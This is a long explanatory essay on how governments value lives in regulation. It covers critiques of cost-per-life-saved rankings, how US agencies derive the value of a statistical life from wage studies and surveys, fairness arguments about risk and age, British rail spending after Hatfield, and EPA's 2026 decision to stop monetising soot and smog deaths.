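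Tengs and Graham often listed one measure several times, using estimates from different analysts. Controlling arsenic emissions from glass plants appears at $2.3 million per year of life saved and again at $51 million. Banning a type of foam insulation that contains formaldehyde is listed at both $11,000 and $220,000. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appear five times in the list of 185. Heinzerling worried that the calculation might have counted a switch from one analyst's figure to another's as a saving, though she couldn't tell whether it had. Even if it hadn't, estimates for the same glass plants differ twentyfold, so a twentyfold gap between two different measures isn't strong evidence that the government is wasting money.

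A year after Heinzerling and Tengs's exchange, the law professor Richard Parker, in *Grading the Government*, extended the criticism to the three most influential studies of this kind: Morrall's table, Tengs and Graham's calculation, and a study which concluded that over half of major regulations since 1981 failed a cost-benefit test. He objected that all three relied on undisclosed data and on calculations that others could not repeat, hid large uncertainties, and left out every cost and benefit that nobody had quantified. He thinks a purely numerical ranking of regulations is a bad way to weigh costs against benefits, though he doesn't oppose weighing them.

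Ranking rules by cost per life saved can miss the illnesses they prevent. *A History of Opposition to Federal Regulation*, by Synapse Energy Economics, points out that formaldehyde causes few deaths but many painful illnesses. Morrall's figure of $72 billion per life saved comes from dividing the cost of OSHA's proposed formaldehyde rule by the hundredth of a death it would prevent each year. Because the figure counts only deaths, it is a very poor guide to whether the rule was worthwhile.

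Tengs replied that the tables also omit benefits of medical and safety measures. Heinzerling agreed, but thought the omissions still hurt environmental rules more, because those rules protect ecosystems as well as people, while a motorcycle helmet law protects only people. Nobody knows how large the missing benefits are. Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002) report in *The $6.1 Million Question* that avoided deaths made up more than 90% of the benefits with a money value in EPA's analysis of arsenic in drinking water. That might mean the other benefits were small, or only that EPA could not put a price on them.

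Parker's complaint that analysts presented forecasts as measurements applies to nearly every figure in the tables. Agencies estimate costs before companies have tried to comply, and Heinzerling expects those estimates to be too high because companies find cheaper methods once they have to comply. Retrospective studies have found that agencies tended to overestimate benefits as well as costs. These errors partly cancel when one divides costs by lives saved, so better forecasts might not make regulation look cheaper.

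Using marginal instead of average costs could even widen the spread, because a rule's average cost can hide a much more expensive last step.

### Ten later rules

OMB's table of ten rules from 1995 to 2000 avoids some of these problems. It contains no rejected proposals, and where an agency had estimated the value of nonfatal benefits, OMB subtracted it from the costs. Its costs are in 2001 dollars per year of life saved, so they aren't directly comparable with Morrall's costs per life.

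| Rule | Agency | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from oil refineries | EPA | Below zero |
| Training for forklift drivers | OSHA | Below zero |
| Head protection in car interiors | Transportation | About $50,000 |
| Reflectors on heavy trucks | Transportation | $69,000 |
| Child restraints | Transportation | $105,000 to $331,000 |
| Protection of railway track workers | Transportation | $523,000 |
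| Treatment of surface water for drinking | EPA | Below zero to $679,000 |
| Nitrogen oxide emissions | EPA | $373,000 to $714,000 |
| Methylene chloride in workplaces | OSHA | $1.16 million |
| By-products of water disinfection | EPA | Below zero to infinite |

The costs run from about $50,000 to $1.16 million, a factor of 23, excluding the rules that might save money and the one that might save nobody. Safety rules again tend to be cheaper than health rules. But OMB generally discounted at 7%, or at 5% for years of life saved by EPA rules. A 3% rate would roughly halve the figure for the methylene chloride rule, to about that of the railway rule, if the chemical causes cancers about 20 years after exposure. OMB also left out several benefits that agencies hadn't priced, including effects of methylene chloride on the nervous system and possible deaths from ozone. And it chose these ten rules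 because their analyses contained enough information, so they may not be typical.

### How much of the spread survives

The issued rules in Morrall's first table cost from about $100,000 to $132 million per life saved, with the ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed at the top. If the cancers from DES would have appeared 30 years after exposure, the ban cost about $18 million per life at a 3% discount rate and $7.6 million with no discounting. The most expensive rule then costs roughly 75 to 180 times as much per life as the least expensive, down from more than a thousand times. Using the agencies' more optimistic risk estimates and adding missing benefits would probably narrow the gap further.

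Corrections like these are unlikely to remove the inconsistency altogether. According to Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994), Van Houtven and Cropper estimated that EPA's regulations of toxic substances cost $15 million per life saved before 1987, and $194 million per cancer case avoided after a court decision required tighter controls. The rules on rear-view cameras and automatic brakes are even better evidence. One agency analysed both, counted injuries as well as deaths, and put both into effect, and neither rule prevents a disease that takes decades to develop. The cameras still cost thirty to forty times as much per equivalent life saved, although these figures are also forecasts.

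The critics have shown that the most extreme figures are unreliable, but the cost per life saved still varies widely between regulations. How many more lives the government could save by shifting money to cheaper measures depends on how many of those measures it hasn't already used. Heinzerling found few unused measures of this kind in toxin control. Most of the cost-effective controls in Tengs's thesis were already in place, and the handful of asbestos and benzene rules that weren't would together have saved 24 lives. The one large opportunity was reducing radon, a radioactive gas, in homes.

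To settle the matter, someone would need to compare the cost of the strictest provisions in current rules with the deaths and illnesses those provisions actually prevented, and record when the deaths would otherwise have occurred. They would also need to know how many people still lack each of the cheap alternatives. Tengs and Graham collected those numbers for 1992 but didn't publish them for each measure, so nobody else can recalculate the figure of 60,200 lives excluding spending that never happened.

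## The view that different hazards deserve different treatment

Even if every figure in the cost-per-life tables were accurate, it wouldn't follow that a government should spend the same amount to prevent every death. The argument for moving money to the cheapest measures is based only on the number of deaths, and many people think other things matter too, such as who created the danger, who profits from it, and whether the people exposed agreed to it. On this view, a government would be treating a factory's neighbours unjustly if it let the factory poison them because the money needed to stop it would save more people on the roads.

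In *Are all lives of equal value?*, the economist Joakim Ramsberg and John Graham (1999), who had warned of "statistical murder", asked which exceptions people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, young or old, safe or in danger. They concluded that such people would want spending to depend on how many years of life a measure adds, how healthy and productive those years are, how unequally a risk falls, and whether the people exposed gave informed consent. They didn't specify how large any of these exceptions should be. The journal version, *When should expenditure per life saved vary?* (Ramsberg 2002), rejected paying more just because the victims are identifiable.

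### Who imposes the risk and who agreed to it

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, compares an asteroid with an imaginary new kind of nuclear power, each with a 1 in 250,000 chance a year of killing 1.5 billion people. He thinks people would accept the asteroid risk much more calmly. Nobody has to build the power stations, and their profits could pay for making them safer, whereas an asteroid generates no profits to spend on stopping it.

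It seems reasonable to spend less on protecting mountaineers than on protecting people who live beside a chemical works, but it is often hard to tell how far people have consented to a risk. Ramsberg and Graham would allow lower spending on a voluntary risk only if the people taking it knew the dangers and the alternatives, understood that information, and got something in return. Driving seems to meet these conditions, but if a side airbag would make a car safer without making it less useful, a driver who is never offered one hasn't really chosen the extra danger. People who live near a polluting factory could move away at some cost, so their risk isn't wholly involuntary. It is probably better to consider how much it would cost people to protect themselves, and to spend more public money where that cost is high.

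### When a risk falls on a few people

Suppose a hazard causes one expected death a year among 1,000 people. It might give everyone a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, or it might give ten people a 1 in 10 chance and leave the other 990 safe. Many people would think the second situation worse. One way to measure the inequality is to add up the squared differences between each person's risk, *p*ᵢ, and the average risk, *p̄*:

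inequity = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

This measure of inequity is zero if everyone shares the risk equally, and about 0.099 if ten people bear all of it. Halving the risk prevents half a death a year either way, but when ten people bear the risk, it also reduces the inequity by three-quarters. Ramsberg and Graham show that people who dislike unequal risks should pay more for that reduction, even if they don't know whether they would be among the ten. How much more depends on how strongly they dislike the inequality, which the formula doesn't measure.

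The National Academies' *Beyond Ratios* describes survey evidence that people care about how health benefits are distributed. Respondents asked to choose between groups of patients tend to give priority to the most severely ill and to spread the benefits widely, even if this doesn't produce the most health overall.

This isn't a reason to let people in great danger decide how much is spent on saving them. Someone who will probably die soon may offer almost everything they own for a better chance of survival, because money is of little use to them if they die. When everyone shares the cost, Ramsberg and Graham see no reason for that willingness to pay to raise public spending on them.

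### People who value safety differently

US agencies each use a single VSL for every risk and every person. In *Valuing Life*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2004) calls this a serious mistake. He argues that if the VSL is supposed to reflect what people will pay, it should be higher for risks they would pay more to avoid, such as cancer. More controversially, he thinks it should be higher for programmes that mainly protect rich people and lower for those that mainly protect poor people.

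Suppose a rule costs $140 per person and cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Someone on a low income would pay only $40 for that reduction because they need the money for rent. If they have to pay the full $140, the rule makes them $100 worse off by their own valuation. Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, calls cases where the people protected must pay "Easy Cases" and argues that their willingness to pay is usually the right guide.

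But if a factory's owners pay, the same person gets protection they value at $40 for free. A low VSL could then stop the government from adopting the rule, and the person would go without the protection because they are poor. Sunstein accepts that the right VSL for poor people may be higher than market evidence suggests when somebody else pays much of the cost. He also acknowledges that people often misjudge risks, which makes their willingness to pay a less reliable guide.

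Ramsberg and Graham's method can also be applied to wealth. Suppose rich people would pay three times as much as poor people for the same cut in risk, and a government can save either one rich person or two poor people for the same money. If it values each life by what that group would pay, it saves the rich person. Someone who didn't know which group they would be in should agree with that choice only if being alive is worth more than twice as much to a rich person as to a poor one. That seems doubtful to me in general, since rich people pay more for safety partly because they miss the money less.

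### Refusing to put a price on life

Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, object to putting a price on life at all. They argue that life is not a commodity and that nobody can buy the right to kill someone by paying the going rate. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* gives Schelling's answer, that the price is for risks, not lives. Ackerman and Heinzerling reply that some of the people exposed will die, and that analysts who count only what everyone would pay to avoid a small risk leave those deaths out.

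Defenders of cost-benefit analysis replied in The Environmental Forum (2004) that ordinary people put a money value on risk all the time, for example when they choose a car. They also questioned whether it is moral for EPA to make people pay for environmental protection without considering what they get for it. Some trade-off seems unavoidable. Wolff points out in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would prevent nearly all fatal road accidents, but nobody seriously proposes one.

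Ackerman and Heinzerling's objection is much stronger when a policy singles out certain people for harm. In *On the Role of Cost-Benefit Analysis in Environmental Law*, a review of their book *Priceless*, Hsu (2005) argues that there is no effective way to put a money value on the injustice of choosing people to bear physical harm because of their race. The law professor Gregory Keating (2019) argues that we need not choose between treating life as beyond price and judging every risk in economic terms. A government can refuse to let a company poison one neighbourhood for profit and still decide that a 10-mile-an-hour speed limit would cost too much.

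### British railways after Hatfield

In 2000 a high-speed train derailed on a broken rail at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. The railway imposed speed restrictions across the network while it checked for similar faults. The timetable collapsed, and frustrated passengers drove instead. Wolff cites an unattributed estimate that the switch to driving may have caused as many as five extra road deaths in the first month.

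Britain then valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million. But the railways spent about £585 million on equipment that makes a collision less likely when a train runs through a red light. That works out at £5 million to £20 million per life saved, depending on the period and on whether one counts injuries. A more ambitious system, Automatic Train Protection, was meant to make running a red light impossible. It would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or close to £100 million per passenger life saved. Rail accidents were killing about six passengers a year, while road accidents were killing about 3,500 people.

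Wolff thinks people should consider what caused each danger before they conclude that this is irrational, as many would. He imagines one train derailed by bad track maintenance and another derailed by a car that bursts a tyre and crashes through a fence onto the line. The same number of people might die, but the public would blame the railway much more for the first accident. They might also feel ashamed to live in a country that let it happen. If people want the government to prevent culpable failures as well as deaths, spending on rail safety may have benefits that the cost per life doesn't reflect.

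Responsibility could justify different levels of protection even within the railway. Wolff suggests that a railway owes more protection to its passengers, its workers and children who stray onto the track than to adults who trespass. He suspects that the industry already spends more to prevent some of these deaths than others, but understands why officials wouldn't announce it, since people would take them to be saying that a trespasser's life is worth less.

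### What exceptions cost

Some of the public's concern about trains rests on a factual mistake. In a survey of about 1,000 people, the average estimate of how many passengers die in British rail accidents each year was 99, excluding extreme answers, when the true figure was about six. Wolff replies that fear is bad in itself and that public information rarely does much to reduce it, so almost useless safety equipment might be the cheapest way to reassure people. That is possible, but officials should then compare the equipment with other ways of reassuring people and count the reassurance as a separate benefit. Ramsberg and Graham recommend counting the social disruption that catastrophes cause separately too, instead of inflating the value of the lives saved.

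It is also too easy to justify spending after the fact. Wolff notes that spending that looks absurd as a way to save lives can look rational as a way to protect a reputation. He takes no position on whether blame, fear and shame should affect safety policy, and his list of such reactions is open-ended. Without some limit on which reasons count and how much, someone could defend almost any level of spending.

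Public opinion doesn't provide a clear limit either. Ramsberg and Sjöberg (1998), in *The Importance of Cost and Effectiveness for Attitudes towards Lifesaving Interventions*, surveyed Swedes and found that the median respondent accepted a 97-fold variation in cost per life saved. Earlier surveys had found much less tolerance for variation, perhaps because they drew more attention to costs. In the Swedish survey, neither a measure's cost nor the number of lives it would save significantly predicted respondents' opinions of it. The 97-fold figure is therefore hard to treat as a considered judgment about how much more some deaths are worth preventing.

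People who die from hazards that would have been cheap to reduce also have a claim on the government. At £5 million to £20 million per life, £585 million saves about 29 to 117 people. If enough road safety measures were available at £1 million per life, the same money would save 585. Many of those 585 would be pedestrians or passengers who had done nothing wrong, and anyone who defends the rail spending owes their families a good reason for it.

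### Telling a reason from an excuse

A difference in spending is much easier to justify if it meets three conditions:

- The government stated its reason in advance, before it knew which measures the reason would favour.
- It applies the reason to every hazard that shares the relevant feature.
- It has evidence for how large the difference should be.

Without the last condition, a good reason for spending twice as much could excuse spending a hundred times as much.

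British spending on rail and road safety does badly on all three. In a 2001 document, the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, named railways among the hazards that cause "societal concern", but Wolff finds that analysts still don't know exactly what this means or how to take it into account. The regulator also said that people would pay a premium only to prevent deaths from cancer, for which it doubled its usual value for preventing a death. The document therefore gave no support for spending five to twenty times the usual value on rail safety.

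Britain was also inconsistent in applying the likely reasons for giving rail passengers extra protection. If they deserve it because a company controls their safety, so do bus passengers. If the aim is to prevent deaths from culpable behaviour, the extra protection should also cover pedestrians hit by drunk drivers. But Britain used the £1 million figure as the benchmark for road deaths in general.

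The size of the difference is the hardest part to defend. Even on the most favourable estimate, the red-light equipment needs a premium of about five times the usual value, and Automatic Train Protection needs one of nearly a hundred. Most supporters of Automatic Train Protection relied instead on its commercial and performance benefits, which analysts can subtract from its cost without valuing passengers' lives more highly. Blame might justify a modest premium for rail safety if the government announced it and extended it to buses, but Wolff's account doesn't support a hundredfold one.

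## How US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life and how far their figures differ

US agencies use similar values of a statistical life (VSLs), partly because they rely on the same kind of evidence, mostly studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work. Making every agency use the same number would therefore do little to reduce the differences in cost per life saved. It would do much more if, for example, EPA's VSL were a hundred times as high as the Department of Transportation's, because EPA's rules could then cost a hundred times as much per life saved and still pass a benefit-cost test.

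### From wages to a VSL

Suppose two jobs are identical except that one kills one more worker in every 100,000 each year and pays $140 more a year. The workers who accept the extra danger for that money have a VSL of $14 million.

No two real jobs are this similar. Economists therefore collect data on thousands of workers and use a regression to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of everything else. A typical equation is

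ln(*w*) = α + β*p* + γ*X* + ε

where *w* is a worker's pay, *p* is the yearly number of deaths per 100,000 workers in that kind of job, and *X* stands for other things that affect pay, such as education, experience and union membership. The constant α sets the general level of pay, and ε is whatever the equation can't explain. The important number is β, which is roughly the proportion by which pay rises with each extra death per 100,000 workers. Multiplying it by annual pay gives the extra dollars per worker, and multiplying again by 100,000 gives the VSL:

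VSL = β × annual pay × 100,000

If β is 0.0025 and the average worker earns $56,000 a year, each extra death per 100,000 raises pay by $140, and the VSL is again $14 million.

Between 3 and 4 of every 100,000 American workers die on the job each year, so a β of 0.0025 means that danger accounts for less than 1% of an average worker's pay. Education and experience affect pay far more, and a small error in controlling for them can double or halve the estimated VSL.

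### What can go wrong in wage studies

Economists rarely know how dangerous a particular worker's job is, so they usually assign each worker the average death rate for an industry or occupation. A mining company's accountant may therefore get the same figure as its miners. The averages are also noisy. In an occupation with 20,000 workers, one more death raises that year's rate by 5 per 100,000, which is more than the average rate for all American jobs.

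Random noise in the risk figures makes the link between danger and pay look weaker than it is. In the simplest case, with one explanatory variable,

estimated β = true β × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true risk and *E* is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the estimate is half of what it should be, and a true VSL of $14 million looks like $7 million. Errors that aren't random can push the estimate in either direction. If accountants earn more than miners, for example, giving both the miners' death rate can make danger look better paid than it is.

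Dangerous jobs also tend to be unpleasant in other ways, such as noise, dirt or nonfatal injuries, and employers may have to pay extra for these. Suppose noisy work pays 2% more, and each extra death per 100,000 goes with a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of jobs that are noisy. An economist who leaves out noise will overestimate β by 0.002, which raises the estimated VSL from $14 million to about $25 million. Omitted differences between workers often have the opposite effect. People who can command high pay may use some of that advantage to get safer jobs, so the safest jobs look well paid and the premium for danger looks too small. Following the same workers as they change jobs removes fixed differences between people, but the result then depends on the minority who move.

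Selective publication pushes the estimates up. A study that finds lower pay for more dangerous work looks like a mistake, and its author may try another specification or abandon the paper. Suppose the true VSL is $6 million and a small study has a standard error of $4 million. Its estimate must be almost $8 million to be statistically significant at the usual level. If journals publish only significant results, every such study they publish will overstate the VSL by at least 30%. Averaging the published studies won't remove the bias, because they all err in the same direction. Published corrections for this bias range from small adjustments to cuts of well over half, so the bias is a serious reason to doubt the overall level of the agencies' figures.

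### Whether workers really choose their risks

Critics such as Ackerman and Heinzerling object to the whole approach. Many workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are, and many take the only job they can find. If nobody bargained over a risk, it is hard to see why a government should use the resulting wage to value safety.

Defenders reply that the method doesn't require every worker to bargain or know the exact death rate. If enough people know that roofing is more dangerous than painting indoors, and can do either, employers will struggle to hire roofers unless they pay more. Roofers who never thought about the danger will get the higher wage too.

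This seems a good reply for visible dangers in places with several employers. It is much weaker for a chemical that causes cancer 30 years later, or for a town with one large factory. But workers' ignorance can make the VSL either too low or too high. Suppose workers want $140 for each extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but believe a job is half as dangerous as it is. They will accept $140 for a real risk of 2 in 100,000, and an economist who knows the real risk will calculate a VSL of $7 million instead of $14 million. If they overestimate the danger, the calculated VSL will be too high. Workers with few alternatives may also accept less than they would if they could easily leave. The worry that employers exploit workers is therefore some reason to think wage studies undervalue safety, as well as a reason to distrust them.

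### Asking people directly

Researchers can estimate a VSL without labour-market data by asking people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying. They describe a person's current risk, propose something that would reduce it, and ask whether the person would buy it at a given price. By varying the price, they can estimate average willingness to pay and use it to calculate a VSL.

These surveys can include retired people, whom wage studies leave out, and can cover risks from air pollution instead of accidents at work. They can also measure what people would pay to protect others, which can't be inferred from wages. EPA notes that many studies find people willing to pay more when a measure reduces other people's risks as well as their own.

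The main weakness is that people's answers depend much less than they should on the size of the risk reduction. Someone who would pay $100 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000 should pay close to $500 for a cut of 5 in 100,000, because they get five times as much safety and both sums are small compared with their income. People often offer only a little more than $100. An offer of $150 for the larger cut implies a VSL of $3 million, compared with $10 million from the same person's answer about the smaller cut.

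Survey respondents may be unable to picture such small probabilities, in which case their answers mostly show that they like the idea of being safer. Researchers try to help with pictures, such as grids with a few coloured squares among thousands. They also offer different risk reductions to different groups and check whether the amounts people say they would pay rise in proportion. We learn very little about the VSL from a survey that fails this test. Even a survey that passes has the drawback that nobody actually has to pay.

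### How three agencies get their figures

In its 2013 guidance, the Department of Transportation averaged the results of nine wage studies to get a VSL of $9.1 million for 2012. It still relies on those studies but has raised the figure each year in line with prices and real incomes. The VSL for 2025 is $14.2 million, an increase of 56%.

HHS commissioned the economists Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt to find studies suitable for its analyses. Their review, published in 2016, gave a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, and HHS uses the midpoint, $9.0 million. Kearsley raises it by about 55% for inflation and real income growth since 2013, to $14.0 million for 2025, then adds a year's expected growth in real earnings to reach $14.1 million for 2026. The previous edition, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley 2025), gave $13.6 million, with a range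 of $6.3 million to $20.7 million. The $0.5 million increase reflects newer economic data, mainly on inflation, not new evidence about how people value their lives.

EPA's evidence is the oldest. Its recommended value is the average from 26 studies, 21 of wages and five surveys, that it used in a 1997 report to Congress. That average was $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, or $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, which would bring it to just under $12 million. Milford's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* gives a similar figure, $12 million, for EPA's recent rules.

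EPA has tried to replace this figure. In 2004, its air office switched to a lower value, equal to $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, based on newer reviews of the research. The rest of the agency's guidance didn't change, so EPA used two values for a time. It later returned to the older figure everywhere because its outside scientific advisers hadn't reviewed the new one. In 2010, EPA proposed a method that would draw on more than 80 studies. The advisers responded in 2011, and EPA still describes the new guidance as under development. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* cites an OECD review that found 30 new American studies between 2009 and 2023.

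| Agency | Main evidence | Original value | Recent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Nine wage studies | $9.1 million for 2012 | $14.2 million for 2025 |
| HHS | A 2016 review of research | $9.0 million for 2013 | $14.1 million for 2026 |
| EPA | 21 wage studies and five surveys | $4.8 million in 1990 dollars | About $12 million |

### Why the VSL doesn't explain the differences in cost

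The highest of these recent values is only about 18% above the lowest, and some of that gap may come from using dollars of different years. White House guidance lets each agency choose its own figure, and there are exceptions, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's higher value for children, but all of these differences are far smaller than a hundredfold.

The gap was somewhat larger in 2009, when the Department of Transportation used $6.0 million and EPA's standard figure was worth about $7.9 million, or 32% more. The Department of Transportation's figure is now the higher of the two, mainly because the department switched to newer studies. Its value for 2012 was about 50% higher than its 2009 value, although prices had risen by only about 7%. So the choice of studies can change the figure quite a lot, but only by tens of per cent.

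The uncertainty within one agency's estimate is larger than the disagreement between agencies. HHS's high value for 2026 is more than three times its low value. The agencies' agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, because they mostly rely on American wage data. If selective publication has doubled the apparent wage premium for danger, all three VSLs may be twice as high as they should be. That would affect how much the government should spend on safety in total, but wouldn't explain why it spends so much more per life on some hazards than on others.

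An 18% difference changes the result of a benefit-cost test only for rules that cost between $12 million and $14.2 million per life saved. Most rules fall far outside that range. Under any of the three agencies' values, NHTSA's rule on automatic brakes would pass the test and its rule on rear-view cameras would fail, even though both rules came from the same department.

Morrall's first ranking covered rules from 1967 to 1985, and few of EPA's analyses put a money value on benefits before the mid-1980s. EPA's first guidance on the subject, issued in 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars, so officials following it could use values that differed eighteenfold. A shared VSL might have prevented some of the most expensive rules in that period, but large differences in cost per life have persisted even though agencies have since settled on similar values.

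Most of the explanation must therefore lie in other factors. Safety is much cheaper to provide against some hazards than others, and Congress sometimes requires a rule regardless of cost. Agencies also differ in which benefits they count, and an agency can have a typical VSL without using it.

### EPA stops valuing deaths from soot and smog

EPA did that in January 2026, when it issued new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which generate electricity for the grid and increasingly for data centres. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone (the main ingredient of smog) and fine particles (often called soot), both of which can kill people. The limits took effect on 16 March, and EPA later corrected technical and typographical errors in them in its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

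In the economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) said it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its models to do so. It would still estimate emissions. EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially because the air is now cleaner and the effects of low concentrations are harder to measure. It also criticized its own shortcut for smaller rules, which multiplies the tons of pollution avoided by an average health benefit per ton. A national average doesn't account for the fact that a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released in an empty region.

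The complaint about averages is reasonable, but an agency that is unsure whether a benefit is worth $100 million or $500 million can publish both numbers. Leaving the benefit out values it at zero, which is below even the lower estimate. EPA's analysts refused to use a VSL and also didn't estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent. Doubts about the dollar value of a life don't justify omitting that estimate. Milford suggests that EPA report the expected number of deaths and illnesses directly, so that readers who dislike the valuation can still see what a rule does.

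A rule can be clearly justified even when the estimate of its benefits is uncertain. When EPA tightened the national limit on fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and claimed as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. If that estimate were ten times too high, the benefits would still be nearly eight times the costs.

EPA did publish dollar figures for the turbine rule's costs. At a 3% discount rate, it estimated that the stricter parts of the rule would cost companies $19.4 million through 2032, while the looser parts would save them $53 million to $106 million. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, points out that these estimates are uncertain too, and that the range reflects different assumptions about how many turbines companies will build but not about what pollution controls will cost.

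The evidence also does not support treating the national limits as the point where harm stops, another possibility EPA says it wants to investigate. Resources for the Future replies that the limits are policy decisions, and that EPA itself found evidence in 2024 that fine particles cause deaths, with no safe threshold. Milford cites very large studies in the United States, Europe and Canada that found higher death rates even at concentrations below the current limit.

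Some of the criticism comes from people who wanted EPA to change its methods. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, thinks the agency failed to reform how it calculates the benefits of reducing fine particles. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, also in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Caroline Cecot argues that refusing to value a large benefit predictably makes regulation look less worthwhile. EPA's spokeswoman had said that the agency was still considering the health effects and that money didn't define their worth. This defense would be more convincing if EPA had treated the costs the same way.

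The turbine rule probably changes few deaths, because its effect on emissions is small. Reilly (2026), in *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*, reports that EPA's 2024 proposal would have cut nitrogen oxides by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, compared with about 300 tons at most under the final rule. The analysis of that proposal put its long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. EPA's yearly estimates for the final rule from 2027 to 2032 add up to anything from a cut of 765 tons to an increase of 220, depending on how many large, efficient turbines companies build under the looser limit.

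The omission matters more as a precedent. Milford reports that EPA also left out health benefits when it finalized weaker limits for municipal waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024. It did the same when it proposed to relax controls on ethylene oxide, a carcinogen that escapes from plants sterilizing medical equipment and other products.

Six environmental and health groups sued over the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on the day the rule took effect. NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* lists the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club among them. The Environmental Defense Fund, another of the six, calls the failure to quantify health benefits unlawful and arbitrary. The oil and gas industry also challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge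 EPA Air Rule* (2026). *DC Circ. Asked To Review EPA Incinerator Standards* (Mehta, 2026) reports that environmental groups and a waste management association asked the same court in May to review the incinerator rule. Cecot thinks judges could find that an agency that ignores the largest benefits of its rule has failed to consider an important part of the problem, without deciding whether the rule is worth its cost.

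For larger rules, leaving out deaths can reverse the result. In September 2026, EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for power plants. The standards would also have reduced soot and smog in later years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost from the repeal are worth more than double what EPA expects it to save. An analyst who counted only the savings would call the repeal a clear gain, regardless of which agency's VSL they were told to use.

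## Whether the value should depend on age or national income

Each US agency uses a single VSL regardless of age or income, although a toddler has many more years to lose than an 80-year-old and richer people will pay more for safety. Two agencies tried to vary the VSL by age and then abandoned the attempt. But economists routinely vary it between countries according to income, and the highest national values are hundreds of times the lowest.

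### From lives to years of life

The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the VSL spread over the years a person has left. If *r* is the yearly discount rate and *L* is the number of years remaining, then

VSLY = *r* × VSL / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*L*)

The value per statistical life year (VSLY) is the constant yearly sum that adds up to the VSL after discounting. For 2025, HHS started from a VSL of $13.6 million and a 40-year-old with 38.8 years left. Kearsley discounts those years at 3% to get 22.5, then divides the VSL by that number to get a VSLY of $604,000. At 7%, the discounted total falls to 13.5 years and the VSLY rises to $1,006,000. If a drug gives dying patients six more months, an analyst who uses the 3% figure values the gain at about $300,000 per patient instead of $13.6 million.

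Viscusi has since made a new estimate of the VSLY from wages. His abstract, reproduced in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026), gives $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3% discount rate, which is close to the HHS figure or somewhat above it. The estimate more than doubles at a 10% rate.

If the same VSLY applies to everyone, preventing an old person's death is worth less than preventing a young person's. The table shows how much less, using HHS's figures for a 40-year-old and life expectancies from *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) of 77 years for a newborn and 11.6 years for a 75-year-old.

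| Discount rate | VSLY | Newborn | Age 40 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $351,000 | $27.0 million | $13.6 million | $4.1 million |
| 3% | $604,000 | $18.1 million | $13.6 million | $5.8 million |
| 7% | $1,006,000 | $14.3 million | $13.6 million | $7.8 million |

Discounting narrows the differences between ages because it gives less weight to the distant years that only young people can expect to live. At a 7% discount rate, a newborn's death counts for barely more than a 40-year-old's.

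### What people will pay at different ages

In the wage-based estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi report, the VSL rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to a peak of $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62, in 2022 dollars. This closely resembles how people's incomes change over their lives. If people valued every year of life equally, their VSL would fall steadily as they aged, which wage studies don't find. The VSLY peaks later, at $686,000 for 54-year-olds, and is higher at 62 than at 39. Older workers may give up more money for each year because they tend to have more savings and less time to spend them.

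Extending the wage curve down to small children would put their VSL close to zero, but in one survey about asthma treatments, parents' answers implied a VSL of $19.9 million for a 4-year-old and less than $9 million for a 15-year-old. Adults' answers about their own risks implied $6 million to $10 million from age 23 to 75, $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92. So people seem to pay less when they have very little time left, but 70-year-olds offer about as much as 40-year-olds.

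The evidence that people value children's safety more than adults' is mixed. American parents' answers to a survey about pesticides on food implied values of $12 million to $15 million for a child and $6 million to $10 million for an adult. When researchers repeated the survey in France, one analysis found that parents valued reducing a risk to their child 2.6 times as much as reducing the same risk to themselves. But they valued reducing it for another adult in the household 2.5 times as much, so they may have been putting their family ahead of themselves rather than children ahead of adults. In Italy and the Czech Republic, parents would pay 40% to 60% more to prevent a child's death on the road than an adult's, but no more to prevent a child's death from cancer. Studies of what parents buy are also mixed. Car purchases suggest similar values for adults and children, and bicycle helmets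 suggest a lower value for children, although that may only be because children's helmets are cheaper.

### The "senior discount"

In September 2002, EPA analysed the benefits of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's proposal to reduce pollution from power plants. The main estimate valued every death at about $6.1 million. EPA also published an alternative estimate that valued the death of a typical 70-year-old at $1.25 million.

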